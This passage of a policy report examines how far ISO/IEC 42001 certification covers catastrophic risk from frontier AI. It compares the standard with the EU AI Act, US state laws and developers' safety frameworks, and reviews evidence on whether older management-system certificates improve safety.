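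The Commission asked for a separate standard because ISO/IEC 42001 is meant to serve the organisation's own objectives, while the Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

The furniture shop left the software for screening job applicants out of its scope. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company that made the software could do the same if it had other products to certify. Under the AI Act, that company must include the software in its quality management system, because the Act defines which systems are high-risk.

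The company also has less freedom to decide how much risk to accept than the shop, which chose its own limit. A provider under the AI Act still judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but it must consider the risks to people that the Act is meant to prevent, and it can't treat them only as risks to its own business objectives.

A certified provider has a head start because it can reuse its internal audits, training records and document-control procedures. It then has to add what the Act requires and ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't, such as reporting serious incidents to the authorities. A buyer should treat the certificate as a sign that the supplier has done some of the necessary work, and ask separately how it meets the Act.

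The Act requires this quality management system for high-risk AI systems. It has other rules for developers of general-purpose models, with a code of practice that covers the most severe risks. A buyer can't learn from an answer about ISO/IEC 42001 whether a frontier developer follows that code.

### Credit under American state law

Colorado named ISO/IEC 42001 in its AI law, Senate Bill 24-205. As enacted in 2024, the law required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by AI systems that make important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. A company that used such a system needed a risk management programme, and the law listed ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework as guides for judging whether the programme was reasonable.

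The 2024 law also offered a defence to a company that found and corrected a violation itself, if it otherwise complied with recognised frameworks of this kind. The defence depended on following the standard, so a certificate would have been useful evidence but not a guarantee. A court or the state's attorney general could still have asked whether the company had left the system in question out of the certificate's scope.

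In 2025, Colorado's legislature postponed the law's effective date from February to June 2026. A supplier that cites the law as a reason to get certified should say which version it means and whether that version still gives credit for ISO/IEC 42001.

Texas's 2025 AI law is less specific. It offers a defence to a company that discovers a violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or another nationally or internationally recognised framework for managing AI risk. ISO/IEC 42001 could plausibly qualify, although the law doesn't name it.

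The Colorado credit concerned discrimination against individuals. It gave a frontier developer no legal reason to extend its AI management system to weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control, and a certificate could have satisfied Colorado's law without covering any of them.

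## Does the text of the standard cover catastrophic risk?

The wording of ISO/IEC 42001 is broad enough to cover catastrophic risk, and a frontier developer that never considered it would have trouble showing that it met clauses 6.1.2 and 6.1.4. But the standard sets no minimum for what a developer must do after considering the risk. A company can conform by writing and following strict rules about biological weapons, or by recording that the risk is small and accepting it.

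### The case that it does

Clause 6.1.2 requires a company to assess what each risk could do to the company, to individuals and to "societies". An epidemic that someone started with a model's help would clearly harm societies. A developer that considered only lawsuits and lost customers would omit part of the required assessment.

A developer could still miss the risk one step earlier, when it looks for risks that help or hinder its AI objectives. If its only objectives were fast answers and few outages, it might never list biological weapons as a risk. The impact assessment in clause 6.1.4 makes the risk harder to miss, because it covers foreseeable misuse regardless of the company's objectives, and its results feed into the risk assessment. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents about the possible use of their models for weapons and cyberattacks, so neither could plausibly call such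 misuse unforeseeable.

Clause 6.1.4 may also apply to models that a developer never sells. It requires a process for assessing consequences that can result from the "development, provision or use" of AI systems. The theft of a model during testing would be a consequence of development. But the clause's list of what each assessment must determine mentions only deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse, so a developer could argue that it doesn't have to assess a model it hasn't deployed. "Deployment" might include giving the model to the developer's own engineers, but the clause is unclear on this.

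A note to the same clause adds that a company can require specialised impact assessments, for example of safety or security, where an AI system is critical to safety. A dangerous-capability evaluation would fit this description well. These assessments are optional, so a developer that runs no such evaluation doesn't breach the note.

The rules on risk treatment also support the case, because they require a company to identify whether it needs controls beyond those in Annex A. The company can design these controls itself or take them from existing sources. Annex A has no control specifically meant to stop a model from giving advice about pathogens, so a developer that decided to reduce this risk would have to add one, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests. According to a note in ISO's definitions, the statement of applicability has to reflect all the risks a company has identified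 and the controls it uses against them. A buyer who obtains a frontier developer's statement can therefore check whether it covers weapons risks.

A developer can also include its whole frontier safety framework in the audited system. The standard's introduction lets companies combine "generally accepted frameworks" with other standards and their own experience when setting up processes such as risk management. If Anthropic listed its Responsible Scaling Policy among its controls, auditors could check whether staff follow it, and skipping a safety test the policy requires would be a nonconformity. Anthropic describes its certification as building on the policy, but that doesn't establish whether the policy is among the controls.

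Some developers also have a legal duty, notably in California, to follow their frameworks. This duty is surely one of the applicable requirements that their AI policies must commit them to meeting. An auditor would have good grounds to ask how the developer ensures it follows its framework, even though the audit isn't a legal compliance audit.

### What the text leaves out

A conscientious developer can thus put all its work on catastrophic risk inside the certified system. The case against starts from the developer that does as little as possible. Neither clauses 4 to 10 nor the 38 controls in Annex A contain any of these four requirements:

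- **A dangerous-capability evaluation.** The company chooses its own tests under control A.6.2.4.
- **A capability threshold.** The standard names no ability, such as designing a pathogen, that would trigger extra safeguards.
- **A security level for model weights.** Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model without the filters the developer runs around it. Annex B mentions model theft among the threats to consider, but gives no level of protection against it.
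- **A condition for halting development.** The nearest thing is control A.6.2.5, on the company's own requirements for deployment, which doesn't apply to training.

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. ISO/IEC 42001 has no halting condition, so it didn't require this pause. If Anthropic had kept releasing models under its existing procedures, that alone would not have been a nonconformity.

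Clause 4.1 names climate change as an issue every company must consider, but no comparable sentence names weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control over AI. ISO put the climate sentence into its management-system standards generally, so its presence here doesn't show that ISO's AI committee thought climate change mattered more. The sentence requires very little, but it shows that ISO can name an issue without telling companies what to do about it. A similar sentence about severe AI harm would require every certified developer to give its auditors at least a written answer.

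The closest references to such harm, to national security and to misuse that harms society, are in Annex B, which is only guidance.

Dhiman reads the standard similarly after comparing it with the NIST framework and the EU's AI Act. He says ISO/IEC 42001 governs a company's processes and leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contracts or the law. He also sees a widening gap between all three documents and general-purpose AI. Timing explains part of the gap, since Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, only three months before the standard came out, and the committee had almost no established practice to copy.

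Another difficulty is that "risk treatment" includes accepting a risk or passing it on. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) avoids the term for this reason and uses "risk mitigation" for measures that make harm less likely or less severe. A developer that bought insurance against lawsuits over a pandemic would have treated the risk to itself without reducing the danger to anyone else.

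### Two developers and a biological weapon

In this invented example, two frontier developers, Alder and Birch, assess the risk that their models help someone make a biological weapon. Both use the furniture shop's method, a 5-by-5 grid on which they accept any score of 8 or lower, but they share a different set of definitions. Likelihood 1 means a chance below 0.1% a year, likelihood 2 means 0.1% to 1%, and severity 5 means more than 1,000 deaths.

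Alder's staff think an attack is very unlikely, so they score its likelihood as 1. They multiply that by a severity of 5 and get 5, which is under the limit. A senior manager accepts the risk, and Alder releases the model with no safeguards against this use.

Birch's staff give the risk the same score, but Birch's risk criteria add a rule that a risk with severity 5 is never acceptable without safeguards. Birch therefore installs a filter for dangerous biology questions, hires experts to try to get past it, and restricts the unfiltered model to approved laboratories. A senior manager then accepts the risk that remains.

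Both companies could conform to ISO/IEC 42001. Each has criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, and each compared its result with those criteria, recorded the decision and obtained a manager's approval. An auditor couldn't raise a nonconformity against Alder for lacking Birch's rule, because the standard doesn't require safeguards against every severe risk, however unlikely.

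Alder's grid has the same flaw as the furniture shop's, because a risk with likelihood 1 can never score more than 5. Alder will accept every risk its staff put in that row, even human extinction. If they had given the attack a likelihood of 2, it would have scored 10 and Alder would have had to treat it. The decision depends entirely on whether the chance of an attack is above or below 0.1% a year, and nobody has the accident records to settle that.

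Multiplying the ratings also hides how different the risks are. An annoyance that happens all the time, with likelihood 5 and severity 1, gets the same score of 5 as the attack. But if the true chance of an attack is 0.05% a year and it would kill 100,000 people, it would cause an average of 50 deaths a year. Muhammad and colleagues warn that static scores can understate the odds of catastrophic failure, and they propose simulations that model rare, extreme outcomes. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company could use either their method or Alder's grid.

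Auditors can find more faults with Birch than with Alder. If Birch's filter stops working for a week and nobody follows the repair procedure, the auditors can raise a nonconformity. Alder has no filter, so it can't break a rule about one. If both companies pass, a buyer receives much the same certificate from each.

### Could an auditor reject Alder's score?

Defenders of the standard can fairly reply that Clause 6.1.2 calls for "valid" results and, where applicable, a "realistic likelihood" for each risk. An auditor could ask Alder how its staff arrived at likelihood 1. If they simply agreed on the number in a meeting, the auditor could reasonably find that the process can't produce valid results, and Alder would then have to fix it.

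Suppose Alder instead shows the auditor a test in which 15 biology students used its model and 15 others used a search engine for the same harmless laboratory task. Alder found no significant difference between the groups. But even if the model had raised the success rate from 20% to 50%, a test this small would miss the difference more often than not. An auditor who knew some statistics could point this out and ask why Alder considered the result good enough to rule out the risk of a mass killing.

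The auditor's position has weaknesses. "Valid" isn't among the 26 terms the standard itself defines. The requirement also applies to the design of the process, which must be able to produce valid results, so one doubtful score doesn't prove that the process fails. Alder could point out that "where applicable" allows for risks whose likelihood nobody can measure, and that Alder relied on expert judgement for that reason. The auditor would have to be confident enough about biology and model testing to insist.

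Even a successful challenge might not change what Alder does, because "valid" applies to how a company measures a risk, not to how much risk it accepts. If the auditor persuaded Alder to use likelihood 2, the score would rise to 10. Alder could add safeguards, but it could also raise its limit from 8 to 10 and have a manager approve the change. The auditor might argue that criteria don't separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones if Alder changes them whenever they are inconvenient. That argument would have some force after several such changes, but it would be hard to sustain after a single change with written reasons.

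The word "valid" therefore lets auditors catch a careless developer. It helps them much less with a developer that measures the danger properly and decides to accept it. That developer would at least have to record its estimate, its reasons and the approval, which a later investigator could use.

### What the developers' own frameworks add

Frontier safety frameworks are meant to prevent this problem by linking safeguards to what a model can do. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, has four capability thresholds. A model reaches the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage.

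For such a model, Anthropic plans filters, access controls for trusted users who need exemptions, red teaming, rewards for reporting ways past the filters, and security measures. Anthropic doesn't have to estimate the chance of an attack first. If Alder had followed this policy, it would have needed to test the model's abilities, and it couldn't have used a likelihood score of 1 on a grid to justify leaving out safeguards.

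The other thresholds cover new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that could sabotage important work, and the automation of research. The research threshold is far more specific than anything in ISO/IEC 42001. A model would reach it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. A doubling in the rate of AI progress would also reach it if the doubling plausibly resulted from automated research. In Anthropic's example, if computing power and efficiency together normally give a 9-fold gain in a year, doubling the rate means an 81-fold gain, because two years' growth happens in one.

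The policy is less strict about what Anthropic must do at the higher thresholds. For models that could help develop new weapons, it recommends security roughly in line with SL4, the fourth of five levels on a scale from the research institute RAND. SL4 means protection against most routine operations by the most capable state hackers. But Anthropic lists SL4 as a recommendation for the whole industry and says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

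GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* records that in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In February 2026, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations in version 3.0, and it had revised the policy four more times by July. In one of these revisions, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it.

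These revisions limit what an ISO/IEC 42001 audit of the policy could achieve. Auditors would compare Anthropic's conduct with the version in force, and a weaker version would be easier to comply with. Anthropic publishes each change, so outsiders can at least see what it gave up. Alder, by contrast, could raise the limit on its grid without telling anyone outside the company except its auditors.

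OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, has three tiers for each of three risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control. A model reaches the second weapons tier if it gives novices meaningfully more help than the tools available in 2021 in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI also covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference, but describes its approach to that risk as exploratory.

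Before deployment, OpenAI runs tests to check whether a model might have reached a new tier. It treats a single round of results as a lower bound on what the model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. It has also treated some models as having crossed a threshold only because it couldn't rule this out. With its 30 students, Alder instead took a lack of evidence as a reason to do nothing.

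If the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI doesn't deploy the model until further safeguards reduce it. ISO/IEC 42001 has no equivalent stopping condition. But OpenAI doesn't give a number for "acceptable", and it uses what it calls a "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI (2026) says that its Preparedness Framework, an older document, remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law.

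Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework follows the same basic plan. The September 2025 version sets "critical capability levels" for risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and links them to security measures and deployment safeguards.

Outside researchers have found much to criticise in these frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls them the most detailed form of voluntary organisational risk management now in use, but finds that they typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. It also finds that they don't fully align with international risk management standards and that no standardised external audits exist for them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from other dangerous industries, because people may expect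 AI companies to provide similar assurance.

A developer's framework describes which abilities are dangerous, but outsiders rarely check whether the developer follows it. ISO/IEC 42001 comes with regular outside audits, but the developer decides whether the rules being audited cover dangerous abilities at all.

### The EU code of practice

Two sets of public rules now give developers less freedom than either the standard or their own frameworks. Developers can choose to follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

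METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, has written a sample framework for developers that follow the code. It requires the developer to assess four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The developer must also look for other risks specific to its model. For each risk, the developer defines tiers based on the model's capabilities and describes the safeguards each tier requires. If a risk is unacceptable, the developer adds safeguards and assesses the risk again.

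Under this code, Alder couldn't leave biological weapons off its list, and it would need better tests. A later comparison version of the sample, also from METR (2025), has separate sections on qualified evaluation teams, adequate resources and rigorous evaluations. The developer still proposes its own tiers and decides which risks are acceptable, but it must send its framework and model reports to the European Commission's AI Office, which can question them. A certification body can also question a company's risk assessment, but only against the much looser wording of ISO/IEC 42001.

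### California's Senate Bill 53

California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in law, so developers can't choose a definition that excludes it. Brookings estimates that the law covers only about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. ISO/IEC 42001 has the advantage of being open to any organisation, including those whose models fall below the law's computing threshold. Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that the threshold would not have covered DeepSeek's models at the time, although US government tests found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar American models.

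Developers choose their own capability thresholds under SB 53, just as companies choose their own risk criteria under ISO/IEC 42001. The main difference is that SB 53 requires publication. If the law applied to Alder, the company would have to publish a framework describing its thresholds and safeguards. It could still set a weak threshold, but journalists, rivals and customers could see it, not only its auditors. The framework must also address catastrophic risk from the internal use of models. It is unclear from the standard's wording whether ISO/IEC 42001 requires this.

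California's SB 53 requires developers to follow what they publish, but it doesn't provide for routine inspections. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's attorney general. Fortune (2026) reports that a watchdog group has already accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and that OpenAI disputes the accusation.

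The table compares the standard with two developers' frameworks and the two sets of public rules.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | Anthropic's policy | OpenAI's framework | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Company's own risk criteria, no named capability | Four capability thresholds | Three tiers for each of three risks | Developer's own tiers for at least four named risks | Developer's own thresholds, which it must describe |
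| Evaluations | Company chooses its tests | Assessments of capabilities, threats and safeguards in Risk Reports | Tests before deployment, with further evidence where needed | Rigorous tests by qualified teams | Developer describes and summarises its assessments |
| Safeguards | Company chooses its controls | Filters, access controls and security measures | Measures that reduce risk to an acceptable level | Safety and security measures for each tier | Developer describes its measures, including protection of unreleased weights |
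| When to stop | No condition | No unconditional commitment, but free to pause | No deployment while risk is above the acceptable level | No going ahead while risk is unacceptable | No condition |
| Outside review | Audit of the management system, if the company seeks certification | Independent review of some Risk Reports | Optional use of outside experts | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Developer describes its use of outside assessors |
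| Incident reporting | Plan for telling users, no fixed deadline | In a separate compliance framework | To authorities where the law requires it | To the AI Office, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | To the state within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Publication | No duty to publish risk assessments | Policy and Risk Reports, with some redactions | Framework and details of model assessments | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Framework and a report on each new model |

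ISO/IEC 42001 is the least specific in nearly every row, but it does well on outside review. Outside auditors must check every year whether a certified company follows its own rules. OpenAI says only that it "may" seek outside input. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in who sits on the company's board, can request an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic also promises a review by at least one disinterested expert for a model that reaches the research threshold. That expert would assess the danger itself, which an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor might not examine.

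### Do developers cite ISO/IEC 42001 in California?

According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law requires developers' frameworks to document alignment with national and international standards, so these frameworks are an obvious place to mention ISO/IEC 42001. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* gives the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as examples of such standards, but the examples are Wharton's own, and a developer is free to cite neither.

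OpenAI does cite ISO/IEC 42001 in its Frontier Governance Framework, which is its published framework under SB 53. The introduction says that emerging standards, "including ISO 42001", inform the company's approach to frontier risks, and it mentions the NIST framework in the same sentence. OpenAI doesn't say that its certification body examined the risk tiers, or that the tiers are part of its certified AI management system. For information security, by contrast, it lists ISO/IEC 27001 certification among the ways it validates its controls.

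Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 shortly before the law took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the announcement, the framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control, as well as how Anthropic protects model weights and responds to incidents. Anthropic presents much of this as a development of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The announcement doesn't mention ISO/IEC 42001, although Anthropic had been certified for almost a year. But the announcement is only a summary, and the full framework may cite the standard.

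Either company could greatly strengthen the connection by listing its SB 53 framework in its statement of applicability. The certification body would then have a clear reason to check whether staff follow the framework. SB 53 leaves that check largely to whistleblowers and the press.

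## What do older management-system certificates show about safety?

Certification makes a frontier developer safer only if it changes what the developer's staff do. ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for anyone to have properly measured whether it does, but researchers have studied older standards for more than twenty years. ISO 9001 covers quality, ISO 14001 covers environmental management, and OHSAS 18001 covered health and safety at work until ISO 45001 replaced it. Like ISO/IEC 42001, these standards require a company to set up processes and follow them, but they set no limits on injuries or pollution.

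Certification reduced injuries by about a fifth in the best study. Results for pollution are mixed, and there is little evidence that certificates prevent rare disasters.

### Do certificates attract safe companies or create them?

Certified companies can have better safety records for two reasons. Companies that are already safer may be more likely to seek a certificate, which researchers call selection, or certification may itself make companies safer.

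Suppose some warehouses get a safety certificate and others don't. These numbers are invented:

| | Injuries per warehouse, year before | Injuries per warehouse, year after |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouses that got certified | 8 | 6.4 |
| Other warehouses | 10 | 10 |

A buyer who compares the warehouses in the second year sees 36% fewer injuries at the certified ones. The gap between 10 and 8 existed before anyone was certified, so it reflects selection. Certification accounts for the fall from 8 to 6.4.

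A buyer choosing a new supplier can rely on the full 36% difference, because it wants a safe warehouse, whatever the reason for that safety. If it instead tells its current supplier to get certified, it can expect only the 20% reduction that certification itself causes. If many customers require the certificate, careless companies will get it too, and a buyer choosing a new supplier will also be able to expect little more than that 20%.

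Selection can also work in the opposite direction. A company with a bad safety record may want a certificate to reassure its customers, and companies in dangerous industries may face more pressure to get one. Certified companies could then have more accidents than uncertified ones, even if certification had made every certified company safer.

### Injuries at work

The strongest evidence that certification improves safety comes from OHSAS 18001. In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) combined certification bodies' records with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics for 1995 to 2016. They found that safer workplaces were more likely to get certified and that certification further reduced injuries.

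In an interview for LRQA's *ISO 45001* (2022), Martin Cottam, who chaired ISO's committee on health and safety at work, described an earlier version of the research. Ten certification bodies supplied the names, addresses and dates for about 1,300 American certifications. The injury data came from a survey that private employers are legally required to answer if they receive it. Employers record the injuries themselves, but they weren't reporting to a researcher studying their certificate.

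The researchers looked at injuries before certification to see whether safer workplaces were more likely to seek it. Each additional injury or illness was associated with 21% lower odds of getting certified within two years, and each additional case serious enough to cause missed work with 36% lower odds. So the American workplaces that sought certificates were already safer than comparable ones.

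The researchers matched each certified workplace with a similar uncertified one and compared how the two changed over time, a method called difference-in-differences. If injuries fell at both, for example because machinery improved across the industry, only the extra fall at the certified workplace counted. Certification reduced the total number of cases by 20%, and cases in which an employee had to change jobs or work under restrictions by 24%.

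The method assumes that without certification, the two workplaces would have followed the same trend. That assumption would be wrong if, for example, a company hired an excellent safety manager who reduced injuries and also arranged the certificate. The estimated effect of certification would then include some of the manager's work. Matching can't rule this out, because a new manager's talent doesn't appear in the data.

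The sample was also smaller than the 1,300 certifications suggest. BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation* reports that the analysis covered roughly 300 certified workplaces. The Bureau surveys only a sample of workplaces each year, so many certified ones probably lacked the data the researchers needed. BSI sells these audits and calls the result conclusive, which is too strong a claim for an observational study. But a study of roughly 300 certified workplaces with a matched comparison group is still good evidence by the standards of this field.

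The result was least precise for the worst injuries. According to Cottam, the earlier version found some evidence of a reduction in the most severe injuries, but the estimate was imprecise. Someone buying from a frontier developer would care most about this part.

### Certified firms with more deaths

The comparison looks very different in Spain. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) used a government survey of 5,147 firms, 1,898 of which had an OHSAS 18001 certificate. Interviewers asked managers about accidents in the previous two years.

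| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified firms | Uncertified firms |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

Certified firms had fewer minor and serious accidents, but the differences weren't statistically significant. They had about 13 times as many fatal accidents per employee, and that difference was significant.

The table compares builders with estate agents without adjusting for the work they do, so it doesn't show that the certificates caused deaths. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues found that certificates were more common in industries with more accidents, which they describe as negative selection. Deaths are also so rare that a few can change the rate a great deal.

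The Spanish results are compatible with the American ones because Viswanathan and colleagues compared similar workplaces, while the Spanish table compares all certified firms with all uncertified firms. A buyer who needs a builder should compare certified builders with uncertified ones. But the Spanish figures show that a buyer can't assume that safer companies are always the ones that seek certification.

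### Obeying air-pollution law

Like ISO/IEC 42001, ISO 14001 asks companies to manage their effects on people outside the company. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Potoski and Prakash asked whether ISO 14001 helped American facilities obey air-pollution law. Of the 3,709 facilities in their sample, 151 were certified by December 2001. For each facility, they calculated the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed it as out of compliance.

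The raw difference was tiny. Certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and uncertified ones 12.5%, a gap of about four days a year. (The paper also gives 11.4% as the average for the whole sample, which doesn't quite fit, so even this small gap is uncertain.)

Potoski and Prakash estimate that certification itself had a much larger effect, about 25 days a year. Their statistical model predicts which facilities will get certified and uses that prediction to correct the comparison between certified and uncertified facilities. Facilities with perfect records and those that were always in violation were the least likely to seek a certificate. Facilities with middling records were nearly twice as likely to seek one, and they had more room to improve than the perfect ones. The correction implies that certified facilities would have done worse than average without the certificate.

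A buyer choosing between facilities would have gained almost nothing from the certificate, because the raw gap was only four days. If the 25-day estimate is right, a regulator trying to persuade a facility to improve had a much better reason to recommend certification.

The estimate of 25 days is uncertain, and the paper's standard error gives a plausible range of roughly 4 to 52 days. The model also works best with a factor that affects whether a facility gets certified but doesn't otherwise affect whether it obeys the law. Potoski and Prakash used the amount of toxic air pollution, arguing that American rules mostly prescribe equipment and procedures, not quantities. However, a plant with heavy emissions may have more equipment that can break. They report that the result doesn't depend on this choice and that certified facilities also do better in simpler models. They lacked data on other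 voluntary programmes, though, which may explain some of the difference.

Compliance also depends on more than how much a facility pollutes. A facility can violate its permit by breaking procedural requirements, a problem that a management system is well suited to fixing. The benefit is harder to find when researchers measure environmental results directly. *The impact of ISO 14001 on corporate environmental performance* followed 116 Swedish manufacturers over 12 years, 66 with an environmental management system based on ISO 14001 and 50 without one. It accounted for improvements the firms had made before adopting the system, and found no significant differences between the groups in six environmental areas. With so few firms, the study could have missed a modest improvement.

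A frontier developer could likewise get better at filing its reports on time without making its models any safer.

### Quality and information security

ISO 9001 is a standard for quality management, not safety, but a factory with orderly processes might also have fewer injuries. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) tested this with a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. Injury rates fell slightly at the companies that adopted ISO 9001, but total injury costs didn't. The avoided injuries may have been inexpensive ones, such as cuts and bruises, although a few expensive cases can keep the total from falling even when safety improves.

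The adopters were far less likely to close, and the survivors' sales, payrolls and average pay grew faster than those of the comparison group. The standard may have caused this, or well-run companies may be the ones that adopt it. Matching companies on size and industry doesn't remove every difference in management quality.

ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, would be the most useful comparison for AI, because stealing a model's weights is a data breach. The evidence that the standard prevents breaches is much weaker than the evidence that OHSAS 18001 prevents injuries. Much of the research on ISO/IEC 27001 has looked at companies' finances or their reasons for getting certified. Breaches are also harder to count than injuries, because a company may never notice that someone copied its files. Certified companies could even report more breaches than other companies because better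 monitoring finds more of them.

A study of hospitals gives some indirect evidence. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block, D'Arcy and Kelley, 2017) matched more than 5,000 American hospitals with records of 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013. Having more security technology didn't by itself reduce breaches. It helped less in hospitals that the researchers classed as symbolic adopters, meaning those likely to buy security tools for appearances without changing how people work. The researchers inferred which hospitals were symbolic adopters from characteristics such as size and age. They didn't study certificates, but a company can also get a certificate for appearances.

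### Companies that do the minimum

Aravind and Christmann (2011) separated ISO 14001-certified facilities that implemented the standard well from those that implemented it poorly. Facilities that implemented it well had better environmental performance than uncertified facilities, while the poor implementers performed no differently from uncertified ones. When Aravind and Christmann grouped all the certified facilities together, the advantage over uncertified facilities disappeared. Ferron Vilchez (2016) describes the poor implementers as firms that hadn't invested much time or money in maintaining and updating their systems.

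This may explain why studies of the same standard disagree. A sample will show a benefit if many of its companies are conscientious, but may show none if many only wanted the certificate.

Suppose two furniture shops have certified refund chatbots. Staff at the first read customer conversations every month and change the chatbot when they find mistakes. At the second, an employee completes the year's records in the two weeks before each audit. The auditors may well notice the difference, and they can raise nonconformities if they find that the second shop skipped required work. But if it has done the minimum, both shops keep their certificates, and a customer who receives them can't tell which shop reads its conversations every month.

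A buyer who relies on the average effect of a certificate can overestimate or underestimate how much a particular company has improved. An average reduction in injuries of 20% might come from every company improving by 20%, or from half of them improving by 40% and the rest not improving at all.

### What happened when auditors stopped depending on the company

Companies choose and pay their ISO/IEC 42001 auditors. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested how this arrangement can affect audits. Certain polluting plants there had to hire a private auditor of their choice every year to measure their pollution and report it to the state's regulator.

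Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this for some of the plants. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group went on as before. In the other, four things changed over two years:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
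- Independent engineers measured a random sample of the pollution readings again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke), but the engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' false readings were just below the limit, as you would expect if they were trying to keep clients out of trouble without raising suspicion.

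Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution limit. In response, plants cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest reduction compared with the differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The auditors could not fine anyone, but their honest reports presumably made the plants expect trouble from the regulator.

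Selection can't explain these results, because chance decided which plants got the new arrangement. In this respect, the experiment is more convincing than any of the certificate studies. But it can't show how much each change mattered. Random assignment and central payment might have achieved little if nobody had rechecked the readings.

The figures should not be applied directly to ISO/IEC 42001. Gujarat's auditors were competing for cheap, compulsory work, while certification bodies answer to accreditation bodies and have international reputations to lose. A second engineer can also check a chimney reading by measuring the same chimney again, but no instrument can measure whether a developer's risk assessment is "valid". This gives a lenient auditor more room than one who has to invent a reading, and makes the leniency harder to detect.

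### The breast implants

There are more than 1.6 million valid ISO 9001 certificates, so some certified companies would have terrible failures even if the standard were excellent. The two cases below are well known because they went so badly wrong. They show how an audit can miss something that later looks obvious, but not how often certificates fail.

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that made breast implants. EU law required a notified body, a certifier authorised by a government, to approve its quality system and the design of its implants. The German firm TÜV Rheinland approved both. The approved design specified a medical-grade silicone gel, but PIP filled most of its implants with cheaper industrial silicone that it mixed itself. French authorities uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By then, hundreds of thousands of women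 around the world had PIP implants.

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP's staff used the notice to hide the industrial silicone and the records of it. TÜV Rheinland didn't test any implants or examine PIP's business records. Comparing how much approved gel PIP bought with how many implants it sold could have exposed the fraud without chemical tests.

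Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU Court of Justice what the law required of a notified body. In case C-219/15, decided on 16 February 2017, the EU court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court also held that notified bodies' role is to protect patients, but left it to national law whether patients could get compensation from them. Schmitt lost her case in Germany later that year.

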